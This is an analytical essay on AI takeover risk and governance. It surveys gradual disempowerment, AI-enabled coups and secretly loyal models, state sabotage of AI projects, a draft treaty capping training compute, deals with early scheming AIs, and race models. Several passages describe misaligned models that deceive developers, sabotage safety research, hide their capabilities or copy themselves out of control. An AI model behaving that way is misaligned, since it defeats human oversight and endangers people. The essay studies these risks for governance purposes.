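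In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička summarises how this would happen in each domain. In the economy, AI replaces workers and then the people who make economic decisions. In culture, a flood of AI-generated material changes which ideas spread, and some of that material may exploit human weaknesses. In politics, AI ends up largely running the state, which might be efficient but would leave citizens with no effective way to take part in governing it.

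Problems in one domain can worsen problems in another. For example, a government that no longer depends on taxing wages has less reason to listen to workers, and people who get most of their news and companionship from AI may find it harder to organise against this.

Hendrycks and colleagues explain why people might hand control to AI through a series of steps that each look sensible at the time. A firm whose managers check every decision falls behind a rival that lets AI decide, so each firm delegates a little more. The systems start with emails and administrative tasks, and later supervise whole departments and supply chains that no person could follow. Eventually, people have lost the skills to take the work back and depend on the systems too much to switch them off. Armies face the same pressure, because an army without AI would lose to one that uses it.

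If this account is right, step 1 of the sceptical argument is irrelevant. A dangerous system doesn't have to get from its starting point to a position of power, because people put AI into positions of power themselves. Rules about where firms and governments may use AI, and which decisions humans must keep, would directly affect how humans lose control.

The main criticism is that the account doesn't explain why people with obedient AI would let this happen. They could own shares in AI companies, tax those companies, and ask AI advisers to warn them if they were losing influence. Critics conclude that the convincing versions involve either misaligned systems or a few humans who end up with all the power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* estimates that the scenario is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment, though this is a guess, not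 a model's result. The essay also argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, because humans are often selfish and incompetent.

Defenders reasonably answer that shares and taxes both depend on a state that keeps enforcing the rules. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on dividends cannot, so people would depend on the state's goodwill more than they do now. Formal ownership can also outlast real control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, although the king has very little say in how it is spent. Critics point out that English kings lost their power through open conflict. Charles I was executed, and James II lost his throne to a rival who accepted new limits. If the comparison holds, there would be a visible fight over AI too.

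Jedlička makes a related objection, that scenarios of this kind include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People act on what they expect. For example, customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. Similarly, people who expected to lose their livelihoods or their vote might organise against AI long before it had the abilities they feared. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI rather than by the AI itself. He also uses the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to walk through it.

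This is a fair criticism of any forecast in which nobody resists, but it is less clear that resistance would protect human influence. If the conflict were between two states, each would have more reason to rely on military AI. In Hendrycks and colleagues' account, people do decide whether to rely on AI, but each firm decides separately and knows that its competitors already do.

### Obedience and ownership

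It hardly matters in the end whether a general or a charity owns a misaligned system that can overpower its owner. But ownership matters a great deal if a system does what its owner wants, because the owner can then do everything the system can.

Most real cases would fall between these. Even if a system is misaligned, who owns it matters until the owner loses control, because owners can differ in how carefully they test it and how willing they are to switch it off at the first bad sign. A company two months from bankruptcy, for example, might ignore a warning that a well-funded laboratory would investigate.

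Making an AI system obedient also requires deciding whom it should obey, which Dafoe calls the problem of constitution design for superintelligence. AI systems might one day do most of a government's work. If they obey the president personally, they could enable a coup that turns a republic into a dictatorship. If they instead serve the institutions of the state and overrule any individual who conflicts with those institutions, the officials nominally in charge may be gradually disempowered and end up approving whatever the systems propose. A rule written to prevent one of these dangers could therefore make the other more likely.

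### AI-enabled coups

In an AI-enabled coup, a few people seize power by using AI in place of the human helpers they would otherwise need. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the danger in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Someone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers, police and officials to carry out orders, and some of them may refuse. Loyal AI systems that could do the same jobs would remove that check.

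Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. Leaders could replace the people under them with AI systems loyal only to the leaders, perhaps claiming to do it for efficiency. A developer's staff could train a secret loyalty into a model, which might then behave normally for years while armies and ministries adopted it. Or a small group could have sole access to AI abilities such as superhuman hacking or weapons design. Rules that concentrate advanced AI in very few hands could unintentionally create this kind of exclusive access.

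For all three, it matters a great deal who controls the first deployment. A model that obeys anyone with the right password is more useful to a plotter when one company executive holds the password than when several people must agree before the model is used, even though its abilities are the same in both cases.

Plotters who use AI to seize power have to trust the system. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who attempted such a coup would probably make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves. The plotters would be relying on AI to take control and could not easily have humans supervise it. This weakness makes a successful human coup less likely, and it might make cautious plotters hesitate. But reckless plotters might go ahead anyway, and their attempt could end in an AI takeover that nobody wanted.

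Seizing power also still depends heavily on human obedience. Armies and police forces consist mostly of people, and even a plotter with a brilliant AI strategist would have to persuade or replace them. Secret loyalties are more worrying over a longer period, because a plotter could put them in place before the machines that would act on them existed.

### Would a government take over the project?

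Perhaps the first owner matters less because it would not keep control for long. Forethought's work-in-progress research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) predicts that a government would step in if a private company were about to build AGI. The government starts with far more force, can monitor the company, and can take it over or threaten to once the company is clearly becoming very powerful.

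The note is about an intelligence explosion large enough to make the first AGI project, in effect, a world government. The project's governing board would decide which instructions the AI follows. If the AI then quickly became superintelligent, the board might be able to disarm other countries, automate nearly the whole economy and stop anyone else from building a rival. How far this goes would depend on how fast progress is, how long it lasts, and how much of it the project can achieve without outside suppliers. Forethought does not claim to know any of these, but thinks nobody can rule out high values for all three.

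On this view, the choice between a private and a public project may be partly an illusion, since the project becomes public either way. Governments can still choose whether to prepare. A late takeover would be hasty and exclude other countries. Forethought would prefer that a coalition of democratic countries lead the project from the start, under temporary arrangements that the members have to renegotiate after some years.

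Forethought's case for a coalition includes a rough count of how many people the project would represent. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to everyone alive adds only about one more. The number of people represented is a crude measure of how many moral views a government reflects, but it explains why Forethought cares more about avoiding autocracy than about including every country.

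The prediction of a takeover depends on how fast the company's power grows. If it doubles every few months, officials have time to notice, debate and act, but if it doubles in days, the company could become too powerful for them to control before they agree on the facts. A government is therefore most likely to restrain the company when growth is slow, which is also when the company is least likely to take over the world.

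Taking over the company would not automatically change whom its systems obey, either. A model secretly loyal to the old chief executive would remain so even after soldiers occupied the office and an official took over the job. If the takeover did work, whoever led the government at the time would control an AGI project. Forethought itself thinks that a government-led project is more likely than a private one to become a de facto world government, because no domestic power stands above it. Other countries would have to check its power.

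### Would rivals sabotage it?

Hendrycks and colleagues think that if a state came close to building superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They would fear that the state might lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate them. Because every state could expect sabotage, none would openly bid for dominance. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear age's mutual assured destruction, and believe the superpowers are already in it.

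They describe a series of increasingly severe actions, starting with espionage, such as reading a developer's internal messages. The second is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with training data or make chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply come next, followed by physical attacks on the buildings, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI.

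Data centres would be difficult to defend. Those above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles. Building underground could take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction. The result might be a stalemate that delays superintelligence, although it would probably not last for decades.

If they are right, it matters less which country is ahead, because the leader cannot safely use its lead. But by the paper's own account, the arrangement works only if states can find out what their rivals are doing, tell a dangerous project from an ordinary data centre that serves consumers, and know that the others are ready to attack. The last condition is hard to reconcile with covert sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable, which makes tampering easy to disguise.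 A developer who blames a failed run on bad luck will try again, so the sabotage delays the project without deterring anyone. Sabotage that the victim recognises does deter, but it also risks war.

Deterrence also needs leaders who back down when the danger is too great. In the same paper, Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials in a race might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were losing to a rival. Leaders who would take that gamble might also gamble on not being caught. Rivals would also have less time to catch them if AI took over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues note that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into one year, and spies, analysts and heads of government would have to reach a decision within part of that year.

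Physical location matters most when rivals might attack an AI project. A project that needs an enormous data centre gives them a target, and one proposal is to build such centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. If developers could do the same work with far fewer chips spread over many ordinary buildings, rivals would have much less to target. A system that had already copied itself onto rented servers in a dozen countries would be even harder to stop by physical attack, and some of those servers might be in the attacker's own country.

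## If a dangerous system would win anyway, what can governance still change?

Even if step 1 is true, governance might still change whether anyone builds a dangerous system and how good the future is with or without a takeover. A short calculation shows how much each of these could be worth.

### The value of prevention

Let B be the chance that someone builds a dangerous system, and T the chance that the system takes over once it exists. Let VT be the value of the future after a takeover, and VH its value if humans keep control. The expected value of the future is:

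B × T × VT + (1 − B × T) × VH

The numbers in this example are illustrative, with VH set at 1 and VT at 0. If T = 1, as step 1 implies, rules that cut B from 0.30 to 0.25 raise expected value from 0.70 to 0.75, a gain of 0.05. If a dangerous system has only an even chance of taking over (T = 0.5), the same rules raise expected value from 0.85 to 0.875, a gain of 0.025. Prevention is therefore worth twice as much to someone certain that a dangerous system would win as to someone who gives it an even chance.

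Prevention also lowers VH, because rules that slow AI down delay medicines and other benefits. With T = 1, the cut in B is worth making if it lowers VH by less than about 7%. With T = 0.5, the limit is about 3%.

This result fails if governance cannot change B. If one company stops work and a rival trains the same system six months later, B is unchanged. Even if no rival does so, one careful developer makes little difference. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of building a dangerous system. The chance that at least one builds it is 40%, which falls to 37% if one developer drops out and to 22% if all ten halve their risk. To keep their conclusion, a sceptic has to argue that no achievable rule would reach enough developers, which is a claim about politics rather than about how powerful the system would be.

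### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who came close to stating step 1 in *AGI Ruin*, drew the opposite conclusion from the sceptic's. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, and they mean the title literally. *Book Review*, an essay on LessWrong, explains that their claim is about superintelligence built under anything like present conditions with anything close to current techniques. The reviewer agrees with them, except that he would put "probably" before "dies". Their claim still allows that people could build superintelligence safely one day, if they first learn much more about how to do it.

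Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build such a system now. Yudkowsky told the New York Times that he would call their book a success if it helped bring about an effective treaty shutting AI down. The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn* quotes him calling anything else "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". He agrees with the sceptic that most interim governance is close to useless, but he thinks rules that stop the system from existing are worth nearly any sacrifice.

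Other people who worry about AI takeover prefer smaller steps. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, these incrementalists and MIRI each believe their honest view is also better publicity. The incrementalists think a moderate tone keeps them on good terms with universities, companies and governments, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful messages and might rise up against AI if someone made the case plainly.

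### A draft agreement

Treaty drafts of this kind go back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing AI.

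The draft limits the total number of arithmetic operations that developers may use to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the training |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

Developers also could not use more than 10²³ operations to further train an existing model. These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the overall training ceiling of 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose cautious limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

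Under the draft treaty, anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations a second. At full speed, sixteen of them would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a banned training run on a hidden cluster just under the limit would be very slow.

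Better algorithms would undermine this. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same protection, inspectors would have to watch clusters of five chips after one year and single chips within three years. Sudden advances are worse because they give no warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, matched about two years of ordinary progress. The draft therefore also restricts research on more capable general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and ways of spreading training across many places. It exempts narrow work such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars.

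### How inspectors would check

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC makes them, on machines that only ASML produces. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory. To find chips already sold, governments would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, power consumption data, tips from whistleblowers and their own spying. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

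Once the chips are in known places, inspectors have to tell training from ordinary use. At first they would need continuous physical access to the machines. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might do some of this monitoring, though Scher and colleagues say the technology is at an early stage.

Research is harder to watch than hardware, but they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. Governments would interview these people and protect those who report violations. Inspectors would also examine the training that the agreement allows. If a developer was using a better method that the inspectors didn't recognize, someone must have done forbidden research to find it.

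The inspection provision in the later draft looks weak. In the annotated version, a majority of a 15-member council could order a short-notice inspection. In the later draft, the council initially consists of the United States and China and, according to MIRI, acts by unanimous consent, so either country could apparently block an inspection of itself. Both countries would run their own intelligence operations to check on each other, which partly makes up for this.

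Verification can expose a secret project, but it can't stop a state that goes ahead openly. Members could respond with sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military attacks. These attacks would resemble the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect between rival powers, except that the attacker would have to explain its actions publicly, limit harm to others and stop once the project stopped. A member would have to give a year's notice before leaving, during which the others could make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

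### Is the agreement feasible?

Scher and colleagues concede the main objection, that governments lack the political will for this agreement, and they repeat this in the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). They propose starting with something smaller, such as a joint promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure, followed by secure lines between officials, advance notice of large training runs and joint trials of inspection methods. They also expect that leaders who understood the danger would act, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade them. Their case therefore doesn't depend on being certain of step 1.

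Some countries might refuse to follow the superpowers. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, acknowledges this and says a ban would have to be strictly enforced. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without restraining anyone else, the next developer would take perhaps a couple of years.

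One argument against waiting until the danger is clearer is that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, a limit on training comes too late, and governments would have to control how people run models as well, which is far more intrusive. Chips would also spread while governments waited, and states might build secret facilities for them.

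Another weakness of the agreement is that it leaves the chips in existence. A state that abandoned the agreement could use them immediately, whereas rebuilding a dismantled industry might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive design to keep the benefits of current AI, and they admit that they may have struck the wrong balance. They also admit that the draft assumes progress needs enormous amounts of computing for training, which was already becoming less true in 2025.

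An agreement can be worth having even if it may not last. Suppose it had a one in three chance of lasting and would halve B from 0.30 to 0.15 if it did. On average it would lower B by 0.05, as much as the rules in the first example, provided that a failed agreement didn't make things worse. The sceptic's best reply is that the chance of success is far lower than one in three, and nothing in the draft rules this out.

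### Time, stolen models and human control

A halt lowers B permanently only if people use the time. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions after, among other things, researchers had solved alignment problems successfully for years and experts agreed on which methods work. They think that five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. (Some critics charge that delay makes an eventual failure larger.)

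AI companies have suggested using early AGI systems to do the alignment research. If that worked, a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that it would, because systems weak enough to be safe may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and systems capable enough to solve it might be misaligned. A misaligned system could produce research with flaws that its human supervisors could not spot. These risks are a good reason not to rely on the plan, though they don't show that it would fail.

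Governance can also make models harder to steal. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* describes a developer that is too cautious to let its best model do AI research but fails to protect the weights. Control of advanced AI could then pass to someone able and willing to break into a large company or government, which is a bad way to decide who has it. Better security keeps the model with its more cautious owner. It also makes it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself elsewhere, although someone who fully accepts step 1 would expect a dangerous model to escape anyway.

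If no dangerous system takes over, VH still depends on who holds power. Scher and colleagues expect that on the current course, one to ten people might control the first superintelligence, if it obeys anyone. Those people would have little need for an AI-enabled coup. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe would also lower VH.

Who holds power can matter as much as preventing takeover. Suppose the future is worth 1 if power stays widely shared and 0.3 if a few people hold it, and that, if humans keep control, there is a 20% chance that a few people hold power. VH is then 0.86, and halving that chance raises it to 0.93. With B at 0.30 and T at 1, this increases expected value by 0.049, slightly more than the 0.043 gained by cutting B to 0.25. Rules about who may give orders to an AI system would therefore be worth having in this example, even though a dangerous system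 is certain to win if anyone builds it.

The inspections also carry political risks, since a government that tracks chips and researchers could abuse what it learns. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the present course carries a much greater risk of dictatorship. To prevent abuse, they would rely on narrow legal powers, openness and supervision by several countries. These safeguards depend on governments restraining themselves for as long as the halt lasts, which could be decades.

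### Deals with misaligned systems

People could try to bargain with a misaligned AI. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) accepts the point behind step 1, that a system able to take everything would probably ignore an offer of less. It proposes deals with earlier systems that secretly work against their developers but have at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future.

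Such a system may have reason to make a deal with humans, because its developer will soon replace it with a more capable model whose goals may be quite different. Humans could pay it to admit that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research and point out security holes. In the essay's fictional example, a company never learns that its March 2028 model is misaligned, so it sees no reason to hold back the model it deploys that December, which leads to a takeover. A deal with the earlier model might have given the company that reason. Such deals would improve the outcome by lowering B, but they have to happen before a takeover.

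Humans and an AI could both gain from a deal. Suppose an AI has a 0.5% chance of getting everything it wants, and humans offer it 2% of the future's resources for its help. If it thinks there is an even chance that they will keep the promise, the offer is worth 1% to it, twice what it can expect otherwise. If its help lowers B from 0.30 to 0.25, humans can expect 98% of 0.75, or 0.735, instead of 0.70. But if the AI thinks there is only a one in ten chance that humans will keep the promise, the offer is worth 0.2% to it, and it should refuse because that is less than the 0.5% it can expect without a deal.

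An AI system has good reasons to doubt such an offer. It can't sue anyone, and developers sometimes train models on invented facts, so the offer could be invented too. Redwood Research suggests that developers pay into a foundation whose trustees have a duty to represent the AI's interests, within the law and without endangering people. The foundation would hold most of the money until better tools could show whether the AI had kept the agreement.

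*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* is more cautious, putting the chance of a large and clearly recognisable range of acceptable deals at under 80%. The people negotiating may lack authority, since no company can promise a share of humanity's future. If AI improves very fast, models may also go almost immediately from being so well controlled that nobody needs to pay them to being too powerful for any payment to satisfy. The essay favours deals that both sides can complete soon and check, such as paying a model to stop hiding what it can do on easily graded tasks. Interim governance could help with authority and credibility by giving the trustees legal standing and settling in advance what a developer may offer.

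### Avoiding the worst outcomes

So far we have set VT to zero, which treats every takeover as equally bad. *Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016) argues that takeovers could differ enormously in how much suffering they cause. An AI indifferent to suffering might build vast numbers of worker programs that can feel pain, or run simulations of evolution detailed enough to contain sentient animals. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) treats such risks as comparable to the risk of extinction.

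On this view, a near miss can be worse than complete failure. An AI whose developers tried to make it care about people, but misdescribed what is good for them, might create huge numbers of miserable people, while an AI with goals unrelated to people has no particular reason to fill the universe with them. Gloor therefore wants alignment researchers to start with the problems that could lead to the worst near misses.

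He also proposes "fail-safe" measures, which would make a loss of control less terrible. Developers could give an AI a simple, modest backup goal that takes over if its main goal fails a safety check. They could also run early experiments with harmless dummy goals, in case one of the systems unexpectedly became superintelligent.

Such measures could be worth a lot. If one takeover in ten had a value of −5 and the rest had a value of 0, VT would be −0.5. With B at 0.30 and T at 1, halving the share of terrible takeovers would then raise expected value by 0.075, as much as cutting B to 0.25 would.

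It is unclear whether anyone can build such a backup. Gloor was writing in 2016 about systems with a goal that programmers specify. Scher and colleagues point out that developers of current models can't adjust the weights by hand to install a particular goal, so there is no obvious place to put a backup. Gloor also recognized that careless developers, who most need a backup, would be the hardest to persuade. A law could require one, but someone would first have to invent one that works. *The moral blind spot in AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that policymakers have largely ignored the subject.

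### Human takeover and AI takeover

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note, Davidson (2025) leans towards the view that human takeover would be worse. He argues that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, while developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour and can watch it far more closely than anyone watches a child. He also argues that a person willing to seize the world is likely to be worse than most people and might be vengeful or sadistic, which he thinks an AI is less likely to be.

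He recognises that the same selection applies to AI, and that its effect may be stronger because people know less about what an AI's values will be. For example, suppose human values have an average score of 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and AI values have an average of 6 with a standard deviation of 3, where higher scores are better. If scores follow a bell curve and only those below 4 seize power, the humans who do so average about 3.5 and the AIs about 2.2, even though AIs have the better average overall.

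Davidson thinks this overstates the problem, because seizing power has more to do with disregard for law and other people's freedom than with bad long-term aims. Developers might fail to make a system accept human control and still succeed in making it care about human welfare.

Much of Davidson's case rests on how kind today's models seem, which is weak evidence. Commenters on the LessWrong page point out that a capable system would behave well in training whatever its goal, because good behaviour earns reward. Another commenter notes that training by trial and error has often produced goals that nobody intended, such as spotting rulers in medical images instead of tumours. Davidson concedes that future models will get much more of this training and that it may make them less kind.

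The best reply is that an AI that took over the world would be more likely than a human dictator to cause extinction. Almost no human who took over would want everyone else dead, while an AI with strange goals might have no use for people. Extinction is permanent, whereas things could improve later even under a terrible dictator. One commenter answers that a dictator with capable AI servants might not need other people either, and that no human has ever held that much power, so history offers little evidence of what one would do with it.

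Neither side has shown which takeover would be worse on average, but preventing AI takeover could still be worthwhile even if Davidson's argument were right. Suppose AI takeover is worth 0.3, human dictatorship 0.2 and shared power 1. Keeping humans in control then has the higher expected value if it gives shared power more than a one in eight chance. Below that, making AI obedient would do more harm than good, unless governments also changed who could give it orders.

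## How could early governance make the outcome worse?

A sceptic can accept that interim governance has an effect and still oppose it, because the effect might be harmful. The most general argument for this view applies to nearly every kind of safety measure, legal or technical. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) present it as a puzzle. They think the reasoning looks sound but the conclusion looks highly implausible, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

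### The doomed climber

Their example is a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet off the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will let her climb higher before she falls, so the fall may kill her instead of breaking a few bones. It would be wrong for someone who knew all this to give her the chalk.

The argument about AI has four premises:

- An AI safety failure is certain to happen. (A failure here is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
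- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things are likely to be.
- Safety measures will probably make AI more powerful by the time it first fails.
- People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

If all four claims are true, people shouldn't make AI safer. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments or locking the front door, because a lock doesn't help burglars become more dangerous over time.

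Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI gains one unit of power a year and a failure kills 10,000 people for each unit of power. If the chance of failure is 50% each year, the first failure comes in year two on average and kills an expected 20,000 people. If safety measures cut the yearly chance to 10%, the first failure comes in year ten on average and kills an expected 100,000.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three responses, which they call optimism, mitigation and holism. Optimists deny that failure is certain. For their response to work, safety has to improve faster than the danger grows, because if measures only make disasters rarer, the system will be more powerful when one happens. In the example, expected deaths would fall below 20,000 only if the measures had a better than 80% chance of preventing failure for good.

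The three philosophers doubt that safety can improve this fast. Every safeguard depends on a fallible person or device, such as the regulator who writes a rule or the switch that cuts the power. Near-perfect safety also requires increasingly precise control, just as hitting a bullseye is much harder than hitting the board, while causing damage requires no precision. People might use AI itself to keep safety level with danger, but the balance would fluctuate, and one lapse could be enough to cause disaster. They compare this to Superman and Lex Luthor both growing stronger. Even if Superman is usually ahead, the later Luthor gets his chance, the more damage he will do.

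Mitigation means accepting that AI will fail and limiting the damage, like putting cushions at the foot of the cliff. If a failure killed only 1,000 people per unit of power, the one in year ten would kill 10,000, half as many as the early failure would kill without any safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues answer that undoing harm is harder than causing it. They concede that some measures both prevent failures and limit their damage, as handles fixed to the cliff make a fall less likely and give a falling climber something to grab.

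Holists object to judging everything by the first failure, because people might learn from a serious accident, the benefits of AI might outweigh the harm, or worse disasters might be coming whatever anyone does. To illustrate the last possibility, the paper imagines a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Only the village can be saved. Saving it is obviously right, even though the first attack would then hit the town instead.

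Cappelen and colleagues reply that nobody can be sure the larger disasters are coming anyway, and that a small one might lead people to prevent them. They add that AI that seems safe attracts money, which could bring the catastrophe forward. But they admit that the overall effect is complicated if the larger disasters are coming anyway, and their argument is weakest there. If failures recur over twenty years and nobody changes course, the expected total in the numerical example is 1,050,000 deaths without safety measures and 210,000 with them, even though the measures make the first failure five times as deadly.

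An early AI failure helps only if it gets people to stop building more powerful systems, or at least to build them much more carefully. The climber analogy obscures this because her fall ends the climb, while an AI failure might not end AI development. People would probably make that change through laws and agreements, so a sceptic who thinks governance can't restrain AI has no reason to prefer an early disaster.

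### Is failure inevitable?

Over a long enough period, it is easy to believe that some AI accident will kill 10,000 people. It is much less obvious that AI will destroy humanity. Two of the three philosophers take up that question with Simon Goldstein in *AI Survival Stories*, where Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive:

- The science turns out to be too hard, so nobody builds extremely powerful AI.
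- Humanity bans the research.
- Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy people.
- People reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

They raise a problem for each of the four safeguards. For example, a ban requires the whole world to agree when every country has an interest in the benefits of advanced AI. (They defend the problems they raised for alignment in a reply to their critics, one of whom thinks alignment quite plausible.) But humanity needs only one of the four to work. If each had, for illustration, an independent 30% chance, humanity would survive with a probability of 76%. The chances may not be independent, since whatever defeats one safeguard could defeat another. Failure is still far from certain in this example, but a 24% risk is not safe. To get the risk below 5%, each safeguard would need a chance of about 53%, and they conclude that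 anyone who dismisses the risk must be unreasonably confident.

The climbing analogy also doesn't fit a ban. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* objects that people like Yudkowsky mainly call for a halt, which is more like telling the climber to come down. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne list bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware among the policies that might follow from their argument. Their argument therefore counts most against measures that let developers continue with more confidence, such as a test that clears a model for release without making it much safer.

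### Cutting corners to win

Governance could also make developers compete harder. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard model of such a race, in which *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI.

- *c* is a team's capability, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ.
- *s* is the safety level the team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
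- *e* is enmity, from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest skill minus safety (*c* − *s*) wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0. Skill mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a team can gain a great deal by taking fewer precautions when μ is small.

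Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers *s* by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is the same tiny amount of extra risk in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. At the point where no team wants to change its choice, the two are equal:

*s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

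If there are two teams, and μ and *e* both equal 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5. If teams know only their own capability, strong teams can take precautions, while weak ones take risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, again capped at 1. The table applies these formulas to illustrative values.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (μ) | Disaster if nobody knows any capability | Disaster if each team knows its own | Disaster if all are public |
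|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In the model, lower enmity between teams always reduces the danger, and having fewer teams usually does. But having fewer teams can increase the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With the importance of skill (μ) at 5 and enmity (*e*) at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

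Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about each other's capabilities or their own, and publishing everyone's capability can either raise or lower the risk compared with private knowledge. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, explain much of this by adding luck to the model, so that the team with the higher score doesn't always win. With public information, rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, while those who discover that they are close drop their precautions to get ahead. The second effect outweighs the first only if small leads decide the race. In the case they plot, public information becomes more dangerous than private information at about the point where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning.

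Information about a rival's progress can speed up a race or calm it, and the Cold War has examples of both. Before 1957, President Eisenhower gave the speed of the American satellite programme a low priority. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik that October, the United States launched its own satellite within four months. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also boasted of a missile arsenal he didn't have, and the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 they had more than 1,000. A trustworthy count of Soviet missiles might have calmed that race.

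A transparency rule therefore needs to treat developers' safety precautions separately from their progress toward a breakthrough. In this model, publishing capabilities is dangerous when hostile developers are nearly level and small leads matter. A law could require developers to publish their precautions and report capability results confidentially to a regulator. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy makes it harder for rivals to build the trust they need to reach agreements, and an agreement on higher safety levels is the obvious way out of the race.

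There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people playing in pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and move one step, or develop unsafely and move one and a half. Unsafe choices also brought a larger immediate payoff, but raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

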